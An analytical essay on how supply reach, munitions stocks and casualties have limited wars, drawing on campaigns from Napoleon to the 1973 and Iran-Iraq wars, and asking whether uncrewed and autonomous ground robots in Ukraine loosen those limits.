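# Supply and casualties as limits on war, and what uncrewed forces change

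## The claim and its parts

The need for fuel, food and ammunition and the loss of soldiers have long limited military operations. An army could go only so far from its supplies, fight at full rate for only so long, and lose only so many soldiers before its government had to reconsider. Uncrewed systems, meaning vehicles, vessels and aircraft with nobody aboard, have begun to change this. In Ukraine, which has been fighting a full-scale Russian invasion since February 2022, ground robots now carry supplies to forward positions, and some carry machine guns.

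The change has raised the worry that if a force needs few soldiers, and machines can do much of the work of supplying it, the old limits on war may weaken, and wars may last longer, spread to more countries or become more violent. An attack reported in November 2026 shows why people take this worry seriously. Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with no soldiers among them, and Russian drones beat them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, argued that the defeat hardly mattered, because Ukrainian factories are producing tens of thousands of such machines and a later attack of the same size could succeed. A commander who had lost a platoon of infantry the same way would find it much harder to order a second attack.

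### What it takes to hold a position

An infantry company usually has between 100 and 200 soldiers. Suppose a company of 120 is holding a stretch of front, and each soldier drinks four litres of water and eats a kilogram and a half of rations a day. On these round figures, the company needs 660 kilograms of food and water a day. It also needs ammunition, medical supplies and timber for its shelters. Evacuating the wounded and relieving tired soldiers both require movement under fire. *Power Projection and the Logistics of Modern War* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian soldiers may spend weeks in a forward trench while drones fly in their food, water and ammunition, because Russian surveillance has made ordinary resupply so dangerous.

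In the summer of 2025 a Ukrainian unit gave a similar task to a machine, keeping a single armed robot at a key intersection for 45 days in place of infantry. The robot was a Droid TW 12.7 with a heavy machine gun, and its operator sat some 10 kilometres away, according to Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). A crew stationed about 4 kilometres from the line of contact serviced it every two days. Servicing took four hours at first and two after the unit bought extra batteries, its commander told Business Insider in an interview relayed by Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. ArmyInform's *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military's news agency, reported no losses of personnel in the unit. Robots need no logs for a shelter, and they "don't need food, they don't need water", according to a line quoted in The Jerusalem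 Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

The comparison overstates the robot's value, because one gun at one intersection does not do the work of a company and the account comes from the force that ran the operation. The robot also needed charged batteries, ammunition, mechanics, a radio link and people further back who need food and water. Near the city of Kupiansk, robots that once survived 12 to 15 missions now survive three or four, a robot-unit commander told Mukhina (2026) in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*. The commander blamed mines and small drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. A hundred missions used up seven or eight robots at the old rate and use up between 25 and 33 at the new one. Taking soldiers out of a position saves food, water and lives there, but shifts part of the burden to the workshops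 and factories that repair and build the robots.

### Three limits

Supply reach is how far a force can operate from its sources of supply before transport can no longer sustain it. It most directly limits how far a force can advance. A truck that needs one day for the round trip to the front needs two when the front is twice as far away, so the same fleet delivers half as much per day while burning the same amount of fuel. Erbel and Kinsey (2015), in *Think Again*, a reappraisal of military logistics, say that supply determines what force can reach a theatre of war, how soon, on what scale and at what tempo. They add that it does not determine which of the available strategies a government will choose.

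Stocks are the munitions, fuel and equipment on hand. Together with production, they determine how long a force can fight at a given rate. A force that holds S shells, fires u a day and receives p a day runs out after S ÷ (u − p) days, provided it fires more than it receives. A force with 300,000 shells that fires 10,000 a day and receives 4,000 runs out after 50 days. If it cuts its fire to 5,000 a day, the shells last 300 days. The limit that stocks place on a war's length therefore depends on how intensely it is fought, and a government running short can choose to fight less intensely for longer.

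Human losses are a side's own dead, wounded and captured. They weaken a side militarily, because a unit without enough people cannot hold its ground, and can weaken it politically, because families, voters and rivals may turn against the war. This is the limit most likely to affect a government's willingness to start or widen a war, though how strongly seems to depend on what is at stake. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study of escalation from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, found that because the United States had little at stake in some past conflicts, its aversion to casualties became a weakness that much weaker opponents could exploit.

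### Escalation and duration

*Dangerous Thresholds* defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. A single missile may therefore count as escalation even if more of the same shelling would not. Thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved, so the two sides can see the same act differently. In 1995 NATO planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for a strike on an air-defence target in western Bosnia only because the weapon suited the job, but Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw it as a major escalation. The absence of a crew evidently did not make the missiles' use seem more restrained to them.

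Vertical escalation is a rise in the intensity of fighting, in the weapons used or in the kinds of target attacked. Horizontal escalation is the spread of fighting to new places or new parties. Duration is how long a war lasts. Some analysts treat duration as part of escalation. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, counts time, along with place and domain, among the directions in which a crisis can move horizontally. Escalation and duration are better kept separate because they can move in opposite directions. In August 1945 the United States dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, a vertical escalation as steep as any on record, and within days the Soviet Union joined the war against Japan, a horizontal escalation. The war ended that month. A border conflict, by contrast, can run for decades without spreading or intensifying.

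For the same reason, a limit can restrain one of these things while making another worse. The armies of the First World War could not advance far on the Western Front, so Germany turned to the sea to get around the stalemate. *Dangerous Thresholds* recounts that Germany expected unrestricted submarine warfare to bring a decisive advantage without provoking a matching response. Britain fought on, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.

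Russia's invasion of Ukraine is a more recent case. Moscow planned for a quick victory and did not prepare for a long war. Its convoys stalled without fuel on the road to Kyiv, and this short supply reach helped to stop the advance. The war was still going on more than four years later. CSIS notes that North Korea has since supplied Russia with munitions and troops. The strain on Russia's stocks and manpower thus helped to bring in another country. If governments sometimes escalate to escape a limit, loosening the limit could remove a reason to escalate.

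### Why real wars stop short

The idea that something holds war back is much older than drones. The Prussian general Clausewitz, who left *On War* unfinished at his death in 1831, argued that in the abstract each side uses force to overthrow the other, must outdo the other's effort, and has no reason to stop before the enemy is helpless. He asked why real wars so rarely reach that extreme.

Part of Clausewitz's answer is friction, the gap between war on paper and war as people experience it. Each task is simple, but the difficulties add up. Any individual in an army can cause a delay, and Clausewitz thought danger and physical exertion were the greatest sources of trouble. Chance adds to the difficulties when fog hides the enemy or rain turns a three-hour march into an eight-hour one. Delay also limits war. Commanders wait because they know little about the enemy, and because defence is stronger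 than attack, so both sides can have good reason to wait. Even a successful attack tends to reach a "culminating point", past which the attacker is too weak to continue safely.

He thought these mechanical checks explained only part of the difference, and that politics explained more. All the interests and hesitations within a state affect its decision to go to war, and governments tend to spend only as much effort as the object seems worth. His history of European warfare shows how politics and material limits work together. Eighteenth-century kings paid their armies out of the treasury, and their rivals knew roughly what was in it. A king who lost his army could not raise another, so he was careful with it and fought for a province or a fortress. Then the French Revolution made war the business of a nation of thirty million, and there was no longer a visible limit to the means or aims of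 war. He suspected that such limits, once removed, would be hard to restore.

Uncrewed forces only partly fit this history. An army of mass-produced machines resembles the revolutionary armies because a government can replace its losses. But it also resembles the king's army, because the state fights with money and specialists while most of the population stays at home. Clausewitz attributed the violence of his own age to popular passion as well as the supply of men, so his account gives no clear prediction for a war with plenty of replacements and little passion. It implies more clearly that machines would reduce friction, but only in part. They take some danger and fatigue out of the front line, but mud, weather, breakdowns, radio jamming and tired operators remain.

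### Degrees of autonomy

"Drone", "robot" and "autonomous weapon" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An uncrewed system has nobody aboard, whether or not a person is steering it. A remotely operated system has a person steering it from a distance. Most ground robots in Ukraine are remotely operated, including the one that spent 45 days at the intersection. An autonomous system can carry out a task, such as navigating or selecting a target, without a person directing each step.

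The word "autonomous" means little unless we name the task. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, November 2026) describes a ground robot that drove almost 20 kilometres with no one steering, on a route that soldiers had scanned beforehand. Its crew used the time to watch for mines and Russian drones. The robot drove autonomously, but that does not tell us who would fire a weapon if it carried one.

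In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) similarly define an autonomous system as a machine-based system that, once activated and if working properly, can identify and pursue the steps towards a goal set by a human, without human input at the time. An autonomous weapon system can identify, select and engage targets under the same conditions. The US Department of Defense uses much the same test, and in 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a version for lethal systems that adds loss of life as an element. Lundgren and Wood point out that the usual definition is broad enough to include missile interceptors and landmines. Armies have had such weapons for decades, so calling a weapon autonomous does not by itself show that any limit on war has loosened.

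In a self-supplying force, machines would do most of the transport, refuelling, repair or energy collection. No complete example exists. Easing each limit takes a different degree of autonomy. Remote operation can reduce human losses without any autonomy, because it takes soldiers out of the line of fire. Autonomous driving and targeting save operators' time and make a machine less dependent on its radio link. Supply reach is harder to extend, because a robot truck still has to cover the distance and needs energy to do it.

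### Three links

The worry about uncrewed forces rests on three claims: that supply and casualties limited past wars, that autonomy loosens those limits, and that looser limits lead to longer, wider or more intense war. Any one of these can be false even if the other two are true.

Shortages and losses may have shaped how governments fought but had little effect on whether they fought or what they fought for. Clausewitz's emphasis on politics suggests this. If he was right, these limits restrained war less than the claim implies, so less restraint is lost when they weaken.

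Whether machines loosen the limits on war depends partly on how many people they replace. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps, has argued that units which make full use of ground robots could need up to 30% fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80% fewer, the Lowy Institute reports. His own corps fields the robots, and his forecast covers only frontline infantry, not the mechanics, pilots and drivers behind them. CSIS expects automation to ease the pressure on logistics but not to remove the basic problem of sustaining heavy fighting across thousands of miles. The shrinking lifespan of the robots near Kupiansk suggests that the enemy also adapts.

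Finally, looser limits need not lead to more war. If only one side has the better machines, it may win quickly, but if both have them, neither may gain much and the fighting may drag on. Bargaining theory gives reasons to expect either result. It treats war as a failure to reach a settlement that both sides would have preferred to the losses of fighting. *Dangerous Thresholds* takes it as almost axiomatic that "people escalate with weapons" and that weapons do not escalate by themselves, but it also warns that faster, longer-ranged and deadlier forces cross thresholds sooner.

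Evidence on whether limits on supply and casualties restrained wars comes from campaign histories, production records, and statistics on casualties and public support. Evidence on whether uncrewed forces loosen those limits comes from delivery records, loss rates and engineering data. Evidence on whether looser limits lead to more war comes from bargaining models, experiments, wargames, and the few recent wars in which drones did much of the fighting.

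## How far armies could be supplied: evidence from campaigns

For most of history, the people and animals that carried an army's food overland also had to eat. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in a series on pre-industrial logistics in *Collections*, writes that a soldier ate between 1 and 1.4 kilograms a day. A Roman legionary marched with almost 55 kilograms, about 43 of them weapons, armour and tools, which left room for some ten days' food. A pack mule carried about 130 kilograms and ate 2.25 kilograms of barley a day if it could also graze, so it would finish its own load in 57 days, or in 20 without grazing. Boats avoided this problem, but only where there was a river or a coast. An army could not take a route that had no water along it.

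### The range of a wagon

Suppose a wagon carries a payload P, its horses eat c a day, and it travels v kilometres a day. Reaching an army at distance d takes d/v days and the return takes as long again, so the horses eat 2dc/v on the round trip. If all their fodder comes out of the cargo, the load delivered is

P − 2dc/v

which falls to zero when d = Pv/(2c).

*The Economics and Logistics of Horse-drawn Armies* (Davie, 2021) reports that in 1812 four horses pulled Napoleon's light baggage wagon, loaded with 1,000 kilograms, about 32 kilometres a day. A horse on dry fodder ate about 10 kilograms a day. The wagon's maximum range was therefore 1,000 × 32 ÷ 80, or 400 kilometres. The table applies the formula to a corps of 30,000 soldiers who each need two kilograms a day, or 60 tonnes in total.

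| Distance from depot | Round trip | Fodder eaten | Load delivered | Wagons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 km | 6.25 days | 250 kg | 750 kg | 500 |
| 200 km | 12.5 days | 500 kg | 500 kg | 1,500 |
| 300 km | 18.75 days | 750 kg | 250 kg | 4,500 |
| 400 km | 25 days | 1,000 kg | nothing | no number is enough |

At three times the distance, the corps needs nine times the wagons, because each one delivers less and spends longer on the road. An army would run out of wagons well before it reached 400 kilometres. During the Seven Years War, Prince Ferdinand of Brunswick wanted to feed 30,000 men from a magazine, or supply depot, 135 kilometres away. Davie reports that the Prince's plan called for 4,800 wagons, half travelling out and half returning, and that all of Hesse could provide only 2,400. The plan needed several times more wagons than the formula implies for that distance. Real wagons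 evidently carried much less than 1,000 kilograms each, or the convoys carried a good deal besides soldiers' food.

The 400-kilometre range halves if a horse needs 20 kilograms a day, the figure Davie uses for an army's total demand, and grows if the horses can graze. Bagnall (1980), in a review of Donald Engels's *Alexander the Great and the Logistics of the Macedonian Army*, reports that Engels put the limit for any army without engines at only four days' travel from its source of supply.

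Armies could go further by taking their wagons with them and living off the contents. According to calculations by John Moore that Davie cites, the 4,105 wagons of a typical American Civil War army could supply it 160 kilometres from a depot by shuttling back and forth, or sustain it for a 280-kilometre march by travelling with it. At the end of that march, the army had to find a new source of supply or face ruin. Each extra wagon added less range. Devereaux reports that one wagon doubled the range of thirty infantry from 120 miles to 240, but reaching about 400 miles took six wagons, and doubling the range once more would have taken more wagons than there were men.

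By the same formula, removing the driver would hardly have extended the range, because he ate about a kilogram a day while the four horses ate 40. Speed matters more than the driver's food. Between the 1770s and 1820, English carriers cut the 130-kilometre journey from Southampton to London from 60 hours to 36 by using lighter wagons and changing horses and drivers so that the load never stopped. A vehicle that does not need a driver can keep moving without relays. It can also make the trip one way if its owner is willing to lose it, which doubles its maximum range, to Pv/c.

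### Living off the country

Since wagons could not feed a large army far from its depots, most armies took much of their food from the places they passed through. The historian Martin van Creveld made this the central theme of *Supplying War* (1977), still the best-known book on the subject. In its introduction, he argued that ignoring the limits of supply had probably ruined many more campaigns than enemy action had.

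Van Creveld argues that before the late nineteenth century, an army could carry all the ammunition it needed and find food and fodder locally, as long as it was not too large and kept moving. If it stopped, for instance to besiege a town, it soon ate everything nearby. Manning (2021), in *Some Thoughts on van Creveld's "Supplying War"*, notes that hungry armies tended to press forward into country they had not yet stripped instead of falling back on their bases. In the war of 1870–71, the Prussian army fired only 56 rifle rounds per infantryman and 199 shells per gun, less than it had brought with it. By 1914, armies needed a constant flow of shells, spare parts and replacement weapons, which they could not find locally. Ishizu (2022), in *Thinking about the Future of Military Logistics*, points out that van Creveld therefore dates the great break in the history of supply to 1914, rather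 than to the French Revolution or the first wars fought with railways.

The American historian John Lynn disputed much of this. His main criticism, in *Feeding Mars* (Lynn 1993), was that a district had only enough mills and ovens for its own people, so a large army had to draw bread from magazines even where there was plenty of grain. He also thought that "living off the land" lumped together very different practices, including plunder, organised requisition and buying from contractors. He objected to van Creveld's statistic that ammunition made up less than 1 per cent of supplies in 1870, while food and similar needs had shrunk to between 8 and 12 per cent by the end of the Second World War. The percentages don't show how much the total grew, and the later total includes fuel and building materials.

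Davie thinks both men overstated their case. The argument about ovens does not explain why Charles XII's Swedes could march up to 1,500 kilometres in a season through poor, thinly settled country while the armies of Louis XIV managed less than 500 in some of the richest farmland in Europe. Davie attributes the difference to the Swedish army being small enough to feed itself locally. Lynn's figures for horse fodder are also too high for half the campaigning season, because they assume wet cut grass all year. The effort of moving a supply matters more than its weight. In Davie's essay for the 40th anniversary of *Supplying War*, an army's fodder weighs more than three times as much as its food, but hauling the food 50 miles from a magazine takes nearly three times the effort of collecting the fodder within five miles of camp.

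The second edition of *Supplying War* (van Creveld, 2004) did not settle the argument. Its new afterword covers logistics in high-technology warfare, according to the publisher's description. Davie notes that it filled some gaps, such as the American Civil War, but did not answer Lynn.

Whether an army could live off the country seems to have depended mostly on its size, the season and the area's population density. Georg Kankrin, who ran the Russian army's supplies during the Napoleonic Wars, estimated that a corps of 30,000 could feed itself for a day or two wherever there were more than 35 inhabitants per square kilometre. Davie puts the density at 66 in France in 1820, 35 in Germany and 14 in Russia. Van Creveld's account therefore fits a moderate-sized army in western Europe after the harvest, while Lynn's fits a large army, or one that set out in spring when the barns were empty. In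 both accounts, supply limited where an army could go and how long it could stay.

### Campaigns that outran their supplies

Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 went well past the limits that Kankrin and the wagon formula imply. Davie puts the French army's marching that year at 945 kilometres, more than twice the maximum range of its own light wagons. The army also had about one horse for every four men. At that ratio, a corps of 30,000 needed some 210 tonnes of supplies a day, including 150 tonnes of fodder, while a corps with one horse for every seven men needed 146 tonnes. Russia had less than half the population density that Kankrin thought necessary to feed such a corps. Napoleon still took Moscow in September, but he waited there for a peace offer that never came and lost most of his remaining army on the retreat.

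The Germans who invaded France in 1914 and the Soviet Union in 1941 could still get most of their food locally, but shells had to come from Germany, as did fuel and spare parts in 1941. On van Creveld's account, as Manning relates it, railways could deliver these in bulk, but a retreating enemy could easily wreck the tracks, so supply grew harder with every kilometre of advance. Trucks could cover the gap for a while, though they broke down and burned fuel themselves. The Germans never took Moscow, which lies about 1,000 kilometres from the border they crossed in June 1941. According to *#Reviewing Feeding Victory*, The Strategy Bridge's review of a book by Jobie Turner, German transport could not keep up with the troops advancing across the wet steppe towards Stalingrad in 1942, and the Germans asked their air force for more than it could deliver.

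Van Creveld attributed the Axis supply shortages in North Africa to geography, although the German general Erwin Rommel blamed the Italians. There were few ports and hardly any railways, so everything for an invasion of Egypt had to travel along a single coast road from Tripoli or Benghazi, and the Axis did not have enough trucks or spare tyres. El Alamein, where the advance ended in 1942, is roughly 2,000 kilometres from Tripoli by road. As a round-number illustration, a truck might carry three tonnes, drive 200 kilometres a day and burn 0.3 kilograms of fuel per kilometre. Delivering 1,000 tonnes a day would take about 1,100 such trucks over 300 kilometres and about 11,000 over 2,000 kilometres. Most of the increase comes from the twenty days each truck would spend on the longer round trip, since fuel would use only 40 per cent of its load. Driving day and night would halve the fleet, so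 driverless trucks could ease this limit considerably, provided they survived.

The Soviet army planned around the same limits. In the middle of the war, one of its field armies had about 55,000 men, a railhead some 75 kilometres back, and only 300 supply trucks, with a total capacity of 700 tonnes. Davie calculates that a typical fifteen-day offensive used 9,000 tonnes of ammunition to break through the German lines, then 1,500 tonnes a day in further heavy fighting and 750 a day in pursuit. The initial 9,000 tonnes would have filled the whole supply fleet thirteen times, and to stockpile it the army borrowed most of its combat units' vehicles for two weeks. Once the attack began, the army lived largely on what its horse-drawn carts had brought, while the trucks shuttled shells from the old front line. An army supplied this way has to pause between advances, but the Soviets still reached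 Berlin.

### Why attacks weaken with distance

Clausewitz's culminating point is where an attacker's advance runs out of strength. In the third volume of *On War*, he lists seven causes: occupying territory, guarding the roads behind the army, besieging fortresses, casualties and sickness, distance from depots and reinforcements, slackening effort, and the possible loss of allies. Only some of these are matters of supply, so an army with unlimited food and fuel could still reach a culminating point. The defender may also be losing strength, sometimes faster, so the attacker's losses matter relative to the defender's.

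Clausewitz wrote that an attacker loses soldiers immediately to gain advantages that will be useful only when peace talks begin. He thought a few attacks lead directly to peace, but most lead to a point where the attacker can only defend and wait for it. If the attacker goes beyond that point, the enemy's counterattack is usually more violent than the original attack. He admitted that a commander could seldom tell in advance where that point was.

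In 1962 the economist Kenneth Boulding applied a similar idea to whole countries. He argued that a state's strength declines as it operates further from home, and called this the loss-of-strength gradient. *Proximity, maps and conflict* (Pickering, 2012) describes his diagram, in which a line for each of two countries shows its strength falling with distance from home. The two countries are equally strong where the lines cross.

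Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at home and country B has 60, they are 1,000 kilometres apart, and each loses 5 points for every 100 kilometres its forces travel from home. They are equally strong 900 kilometres from A, where both have 55. If A attacks B at home, it is weaker, with 50 against 60. If better transport halves the loss for both, A arrives with 75 and is stronger than B even on B's own ground. B has the same transport, but distance no longer protects it. Better transport therefore tends to favour the stronger country, even when both have it. It need not cause a war, since a government that expects to lose may give in.

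Drawing Boulding's gradient as a straight line is a simplification. The 500 wagons in the earlier table deliver 60 tonnes a day at 100 kilometres, 20 at 200 and fewer than 7 at 300, so an army that depended on them would lose most of its supply early in its advance. Forward bases also alter the gradient. In *Risk Distance*, Demarest, Welch and Bartles (2016) connect the gradient to the culminating point and note that Boulding used it to argue for stationing American troops in Europe instead of adding to total American military power, particularly nuclear weapons.

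The gradient has proved hard to measure. By 1989 Boulding thought it "virtually impossible" to put a number on a state's power. Researchers have had more success measuring distance, which Fearon (2013), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648*, counts among the things that favour defence. Pickering tested ten measures of the distance between states on more than 553,000 observations, each covering one pair of states in one year between 1946 and 2001, of which 294 involved war. He concluded that distance is still important in explaining conflict. This is weaker evidence about supply than it may seem, because neighbours also have more to quarrel about.

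*The Supply Side Determinants of Territory and Conflict*, which extends Boulding's model, avoids this difficulty by changing the costs directly in a laboratory experiment. Raising the fixed cost of entering a conflict made players more likely to end up with exclusive territories. If governments behave the same way, forces that are cheap to send would leave more ground in dispute. But the players risked only money, and the experiment did not involve armies or machines.

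### Did the halts shorten wars?

In all these campaigns except the Soviet one, an offensive stopped or collapsed at least partly because of supply problems, but the war continued. After Napoleon's retreat from Moscow, Prussia and Austria joined his enemies, and the fighting went on until the allies took Paris in 1814. Germany fought on for three and a half years after failing to take Moscow in 1941. In both cases, the attackers' short supply reach saved the defenders and so made the war longer than a quick conquest would have been.

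Better supply would not necessarily have brought peace sooner, because advancing farther helps an attacker end a war only if the territory it gains makes the defender give up or leaves the defender unable to continue. Napoleon reached Moscow, and the Tsar still refused to negotiate. The Soviet government had moved much of its industry east by the end of 1941 and might well have fought on even if it had lost Moscow.

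The Allies' lack of fuel in autumn 1944 is the best candidate for a shortage that prolonged a war. They broke out of Normandy in August, crossed France within weeks and ran short of fuel near the German border in September. They had captured the port of Antwerp early that month, but the first convoy could not unload there until late November. One question in the second edition of van Creveld's book, according to its publisher, is whether the war in Europe could have ended in 1944. The case that it could have is fairly good. The Allies were by then much stronger, and Germany fought until they had overrun it, so an earlier conquest would probably have ended the war earlier. But this assumes that the Germans could not have recovered behind the Rhine, and more fuel would not have guaranteed that.

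In the Gulf War of 1991, the American-led coalition spent six months bringing in troops and stocks, and the ground fighting then took about 100 hours, according to Ishizu. Good supply was only part of the reason the much stronger coalition won so quickly. It also had command of the air and a limited aim, to drive Iraq out of Kuwait.

The First World War is harder to judge. If the German armies had been able to keep up their advance in 1914, they might have beaten France that year, which would have made the war in the west much shorter. They failed partly because of supply, but also because their troops were exhausted and the French and British counterattacked on the Marne. After that, good supply may have prolonged the war more than bad supply did. An eighteenth-century army that stayed in one place for months used up the local food and had to leave, but railways allowed millions of men to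 stay in the same trenches for years. Railways also helped the defender at least as much as the attacker, because the defender could bring up reserves by train while the attacker moved away from its railheads across broken ground. According to The Strategy Bridge, Turner concludes that German railways, though efficient, did not decide the war on the Western Front, which remained a stalemate until the Americans arrived in 1918.

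Armies with poor transport also fought long wars. A British army record from the War of the Spanish Succession covers twelve years (4,387 days). The army spent about half of those days in the field and marched on only 500, according to Davie. Slow supply and winter breaks kept the fighting at a low intensity, which governments could sustain for a long time.

A force that can travel further may end a war sooner, especially if its enemy cannot do the same, but being able to stay in place longer can prolong the war. The ground robots that now carry food and ammunition to Ukrainian trenches have so far mostly helped soldiers hold their positions, so they are more like the railways of 1915 than the trucks that ran out of fuel in 1944.

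## Wars that ran short of munitions: case histories

In most of these campaigns the supplies existed, but transport could not get them to the army. Governments have also run short of the munitions themselves. A government in that position can stop fighting, fight less intensely, make more munitions or get them from another country. Its choice depends largely on whether its stocks will last until new supplies arrive.

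### The shell shortage of 1914–15

France entered the First World War with some 4,000 field guns of 75-millimetre calibre and roughly 1,300 shells for each. It planned to make about 13,000 more shells a day in total, or about three per gun, which a good crew could fire in 15 seconds. By mid-September 1914 the French army was rationing its shells. Britain, Germany and Russia also ran short within months, because they too had prepared for a short war.

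In Britain the shortage helped bring down a government. A British attack at Aubers Ridge failed on 9 May 1915, *The Times* blamed a lack of shells, and a coalition took office later that month. David Lloyd George took charge of a new Ministry of Munitions, which turned private factories over to shell-making and brought large numbers of women into them. British factories delivered about half a million shells in 1914, six million in 1915 and more than 45 million in 1916. The British blockade cut Germany off from the Chilean nitrates it needed for explosives, and its chemical industry learned to make nitrates from nitrogen in the air.

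No government made peace because of the shell shortage. For about a year it limited how heavily armies could bombard each other, but all of them were short at the same time, and trenches protected defenders. Russia suffered most. It lost Poland in the summer of 1915, though historians disagree about how much the lack of shells was to blame, and it fought on for two more years. Once the factories caught up, the fighting became more intense. In the week before the infantry attacked on the Somme on 1 July 1916, British guns fired about 1.5 million shells, three times as many as British factories had delivered in all of 1914.

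### India and Pakistan, 1965

A shortage of munitions helped end the 1965 war between India and Pakistan. Pakistan's army relied on American equipment, and American aid had left it with only a small reserve of ammunition, usually estimated at about 30 days' supply. Indian troops crossed the border near Lahore on 6 September. Two days later the United States suspended military supplies to both countries. The embargo hurt Pakistan more, because India had its own ordnance factories and also bought weapons from the Soviet Union. On 20 September the UN Security Council demanded a ceasefire, and the fighting stopped on the 23rd.

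According to Indian accounts, Pakistan had by then used about 80 per cent of its ammunition, and India had fired only 14 per cent of its frontline stock. If those figures are right, and both armies had kept firing at their average rate over the 17 days since 6 September, Pakistan would have run out in about four more days and India in about three and a half months.

India also stopped, although it was not short of ammunition. Its prime minister, Lal Bahadur Shastri, had asked the army chief, General J. N. Chaudhuri, whether India could win if the war went on a little longer. Chaudhuri reportedly replied that the army had used most of its frontline ammunition, and India may have accepted the ceasefire partly because of this mistaken answer.

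The ammunition figures come from one side and are disputed, and both governments had other reasons to stop fighting. Neither army was making much progress, China was threatening India on another border, and Washington and Moscow both wanted the war over. Pakistan's president, Ayub Khan, reportedly flew in secret to Beijing, where Chinese leaders advised a long war of resistance. He rejected the advice. China could offer encouragement and some weapons, but it could not replace American shells and spare parts within days.

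### The October war of 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Three days later the Israeli ambassador in Washington, Simcha Dinitz, told Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, that Israel had lost 49 aircraft and about 500 of its 1,800 tanks. On 12 October the Israeli government, partly because of its losses and its doubts about resupply, agreed to a ceasefire that would have left Egyptian troops on the eastern side of the Suez Canal, which they had captured at the start of the war. The Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, refused. Egypt was ahead, and the Soviet Union had already begun to fly in weapons.

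The first large American transports landed in Israel on 14 October. Over the following month the United States flew in about 22,000 tons of supplies. The Soviet Union delivered between 12,500 and 15,000 tons to its clients by air and much more by sea. Much of the American cargo arrived after the fighting had ended, but Israeli commanders who knew it was coming could use ammunition they would otherwise have saved.

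Israeli troops crossed the canal on the night of 15 October, and within a week Egypt needed a ceasefire more than Israel did. The Security Council called for one on 22 October, but the fighting continued, and Israel surrounded Egypt's Third Army. When the Soviet Union threatened to send troops, the United States raised the alert level of its forces, including its nuclear forces. Kissinger then pressed Israel to let food and water through to the trapped army, and Israel relented.

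Israel's shortage had made it willing to accept a ceasefire on 12 October, but Sadat also had to agree, and Israel's apparent weakness gave him less reason to. Resupply then helped prolong the war for nearly two more weeks and into a superpower crisis. It also gave Washington much of the influence it used to end the war.

### Iran and Iraq, 1980–88

When Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980, Iran's forces depended on American aircraft and tanks, and the United States had stopped sending spare parts after Iranian students took its embassy staff hostage in 1979. Iran stripped some aircraft for parts to keep others flying. It also bought parts on the black market and from Israel, got weapons from North Korea, China, Libya and Syria, and expanded its own factories. From 1983 the United States urged other countries not to arm Iran, then secretly sold it more than 2,000 anti-tank missiles in 1985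 and 1986. Iraq had better access to weapons. The Soviet Union held back deliveries at first but then resumed them, France sold Iraq aircraft and missiles, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait lent it the money to pay.

Iran also made up for missing equipment with people. It sent volunteers, many of them teenagers, against Iraqi positions that an army with more tanks and artillery would have shelled first. This kept the war going, but an enormous number of people died. A government that fights with uncrewed forces would do the reverse, using up equipment to spare people. Fewer of its soldiers would die, but it would depend more on its stocks of equipment.

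A letter from Iran's leader, Ayatollah Khomeini, gives unusually direct evidence of how shortage affected the end of the Iran-Iraq War. He wrote it to senior officials in July 1988 to explain why he was accepting a ceasefire, and the former president Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani published it in 2006. Khomeini cited a report from the commander of the Revolutionary Guards, who expected no victories for five years and wanted 350 infantry brigades, 2,500 tanks, 3,000 guns and 300 combat aircraft to go on the offensive after that. Iran had no prospect of getting them. Khomeini also cited officials who had told him that the government could not pay for the war.

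Shortage contributed to Iran's decision to accept a ceasefire in 1988, but only after eight years of war. Iran still had ammunition, but it lacked the means to win and had recently lost ground that it had taken years to capture. Iraqi missiles were hitting Tehran, Iraq was using poison gas at the front, and fewer Iranians were volunteering.

### A patron's leverage

Suppose a client state has 20,000 shells, fires 2,000 a day and makes 500 a day. Without help, it runs out in about 13 days. If a patron delivers 1,000 a day, the stock lasts 40 days, and if the patron delivers 1,500, it lasts indefinitely. The patron can therefore decide whether its client is able to fight for about two weeks or for as long as the client's people will tolerate the war.

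A threat to stop deliveries works only if the client believes it, and the patron often has as much to lose as the client. In 1973 the United States did not want Israel to lose to Soviet-armed states. It could press Israel over Egypt's Third Army because Israel was winning by then, and the pressure denied Israel a larger victory without putting it in danger. Leverage also shrinks once the shells have arrived, so a patron that delivers a year's supply in advance gives up most of its influence over the client for that year.

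Israel relied on an ally for the materiel to continue its war in Gaza, CSIS notes. The United States began flying munitions, spare parts and interceptors into Israeli air bases soon after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and the war was still going on two years later. In May 2024 the Biden administration held back a shipment of heavy bombs to discourage an assault on Rafah, but Israel attacked anyway. It had other bombs, and most American deliveries continued.

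Withholding credit can put pressure on a country at war, just as withholding weapons can. By late 1916 Britain was buying munitions in the United States on borrowed money. That November, with President Woodrow Wilson's encouragement, the Federal Reserve Board warned American investors against unsecured loans to the Allies. Wilson wanted to push the Allies towards a negotiated peace. The British Treasury feared that it would soon be unable to pay for American supplies. Germany's submarine campaign brought the United States into the war in April 1917, before the pressure had been fully tested.

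### Iran, Israel and the United States, 2025–26

How fast a defender uses interceptors, the missiles that shoot down other missiles, depends mainly on how many missiles the enemy fires. In the Twelve-Day War of June 2025, Iran launched about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel. According to CSIS's *The Depleting Missile Defense Interceptor Inventory*, American forces helped defend Israel with more than 150 interceptors from THAAD, a land-based system, and about 80 SM-3s fired from ships. The United States had received only 534 THAAD interceptors for its stocks, had taken no deliveries since July 2023 and expected none until April 2027.

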